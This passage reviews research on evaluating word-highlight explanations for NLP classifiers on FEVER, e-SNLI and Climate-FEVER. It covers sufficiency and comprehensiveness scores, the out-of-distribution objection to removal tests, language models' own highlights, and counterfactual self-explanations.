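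In the FEVER claim about *No Way Out*, which Tan also discusses, the highlight omits the album's title and has a sufficiency of only 0.005. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the annotator. In a Wikipedia comment, the annotator highlighted one personal attack and missed another. The highlight's sufficiency is 1.0, but its comprehensiveness is 0.001 because the model could still make the same prediction from the second attack when the first was removed.

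In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", the two words that conflict, but sufficiency is only 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that the words conflict.

The FEVER case is less clear-cut than they suggest. A sufficiency of 0.005 means that the model's confidence fell by 0.995. Since this version of FEVER has only two labels, the model must have become almost certain of the opposite one. Leaving out the album's title might reasonably make a model unsure, but it doesn't justify near-certainty in the wrong answer, especially when the claim and the evidence both mention 1997.

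Their explanation of the e-SNLI case is also doubtful. The highlight's comprehensiveness is 0.999, meaning that removing "sits" and "laying" eliminated almost all of the model's confidence, so those words clearly mattered in the full sentences. The model may have been unable to interpret them without the rest of the text.

### The objection about cut-up text

Both cases could reflect a general problem with removal tests. A model trained on complete sentences has never seen inputs like "sits laying", so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

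Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection most fully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that when a model's prediction changes after words are removed, the removal caused the change. But training data doesn't teach the model how to respond to fragments, so the size of the change depends partly on arbitrary things such as the model's random starting weights. People who read a sufficiency score expect it to reflect what the model learned.

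The way researchers remove words also affects the measured accuracy. Carton and colleagues deleted them. Hase and colleagues found that deleting random words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review extracts by up to 4.7 percentage points more than leaving the words in place and preventing the model from attending to them.

To fix this, they add a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, but an average of 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones.

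The new training also changed the explanation scores. One of the paper's methods tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. For an ordinary BERT model on SNLI, the best selections had a sufficiency of −1.5 points on ERASER's scale, where low is good. This means the model was slightly more confident with those few words than with the whole sentence pair. After the new training, sufficiency was 15.4. On FEVER, comprehensiveness fell from 32.5 to 18.8. Machine explanations had apparently scored well partly because fragments of text can push an ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

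Hase and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons between human and machine explanations may be unfair, although they did not test human highlights. A search can find odd fragments that happen to make a model confident, which annotators can't do because they never see the model's output. Testing on cut-up text could therefore make machine explanations look better than they are and human ones look worse.

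The remedy produces a different model, so it can't correct the scores of one already in use. It also trains the model to answer "contradiction" even if the only words left are "a" and "the", which rewards guessing. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) instead proposes versions of the two measures that weaken words to different degrees without removing them entirely. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) examines how far someone could deliberately raise removal-based scores, which would make those scores risky targets for a competition.

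### Language models' own highlights

Fayyaz and colleagues asked a language model which words mattered in e-SNLI and FEVER examples and compared its choices with human highlights. They also masked the words chosen by the model, by people or by other methods, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

The test was not very informative before Mistral-7B was trained on the task. The model labelled only 31% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about what it would get by guessing, and masking every word changed none of its answers. No highlight can do well on this test if the model gives nearly the same answer whatever the input.

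They then trained three models on each task and repeated the test on 300 items per dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. "Gradients" means the words the model's output was most sensitive to.

| Dataset | Model | Random words | Model's own choice | Gradients | Human highlights | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
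| e-SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 26.7 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-3-8B | 28.3 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 8.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 29.7 |

Masking the human highlights changed 61% to 87% as many answers as masking everything. This is good evidence that the highlights include much of what a model needs once it has learned the task. On e-SNLI, their lead over gradients is small enough that it could be due to chance.

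The models' own choices did worst, and on e-SNLI two of the three models chose words that mattered less than random ones. This may be partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models' own highlights. In the latest version of the paper, they test Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral without training them on the tasks. On film-review extracts and news articles about forced labour, masking the models' highlights reduced the models' confidence at least as much as masking human highlights, especially for the first few words masked.

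However, Brandl and Eberle chose the order of masking by checking which highlighted words reduced confidence most when masked. The effect was weaker when they masked the models' highlights in random order. A longer highlight also gives this procedure more words to choose from. They tested only items the model labelled correctly, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included the errors, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

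### New highlights for Climate-FEVER

Brandl and Eberle also collected highlights for Climate-FEVER, a dataset of 1,535 real claims about climate change. Each claim comes with five automatically retrieved Wikipedia extracts. Three annotators marked words that supported or contradicted about 100 of the claims.

The average kappa between two annotators was only 0.36. Agreement was low because annotators had to decide whether loosely matching evidence was relevant before they could decide which words to mark. For example, one claim says that the polar bear population has been growing but doesn't specify a period or place. Some of its extracts cover particular years, and one mentions bears without specifying polar bears. FEVER's annotators rarely faced this difficulty to the same degree because they wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences.

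Gemma 3's highlights had a kappa of 0.24 with the merged human ones, and the other models' had between 0.12 and 0.18. On the English film-review extracts, most models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Gemma 3's 0.24 is less poor than it seems, given how little the annotators agreed with each other. But the comparison leaves out extracts that the model misclassified, which probably helped the models. Brandl and Eberle did not run their masking tests on Climate-FEVER, so it is unknown whether the words people marked there mattered to the models.

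### Editing the text instead of deleting words

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used a test that doesn't leave fragments of text. They asked a model to label a text, make the smallest edit that would change its own label, and then label the edited version. In the pair about the children playing soccer, changing "ten" to "five" should be enough to change the label. They measured how often the label changed and what share of the edits fell on words that people had highlighted.

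In a test of ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on e-SNLI and film reviews, larger models were much better at editing a text to change their own answer. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Larger models' edits also fell more often on human highlights (the correlation with model size was 0.78). This supports the idea that people and capable models find many of the same words important. It doesn't prove that the models originally relied on those words, because an edit can change an answer by adding something new, such as "not".

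Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key words behind their answers before editing. The edits then matched human highlights more closely but changed the models' answers less often. The request may have led the models to pick words that look like good reasons, whether or not their own answers depended on them.
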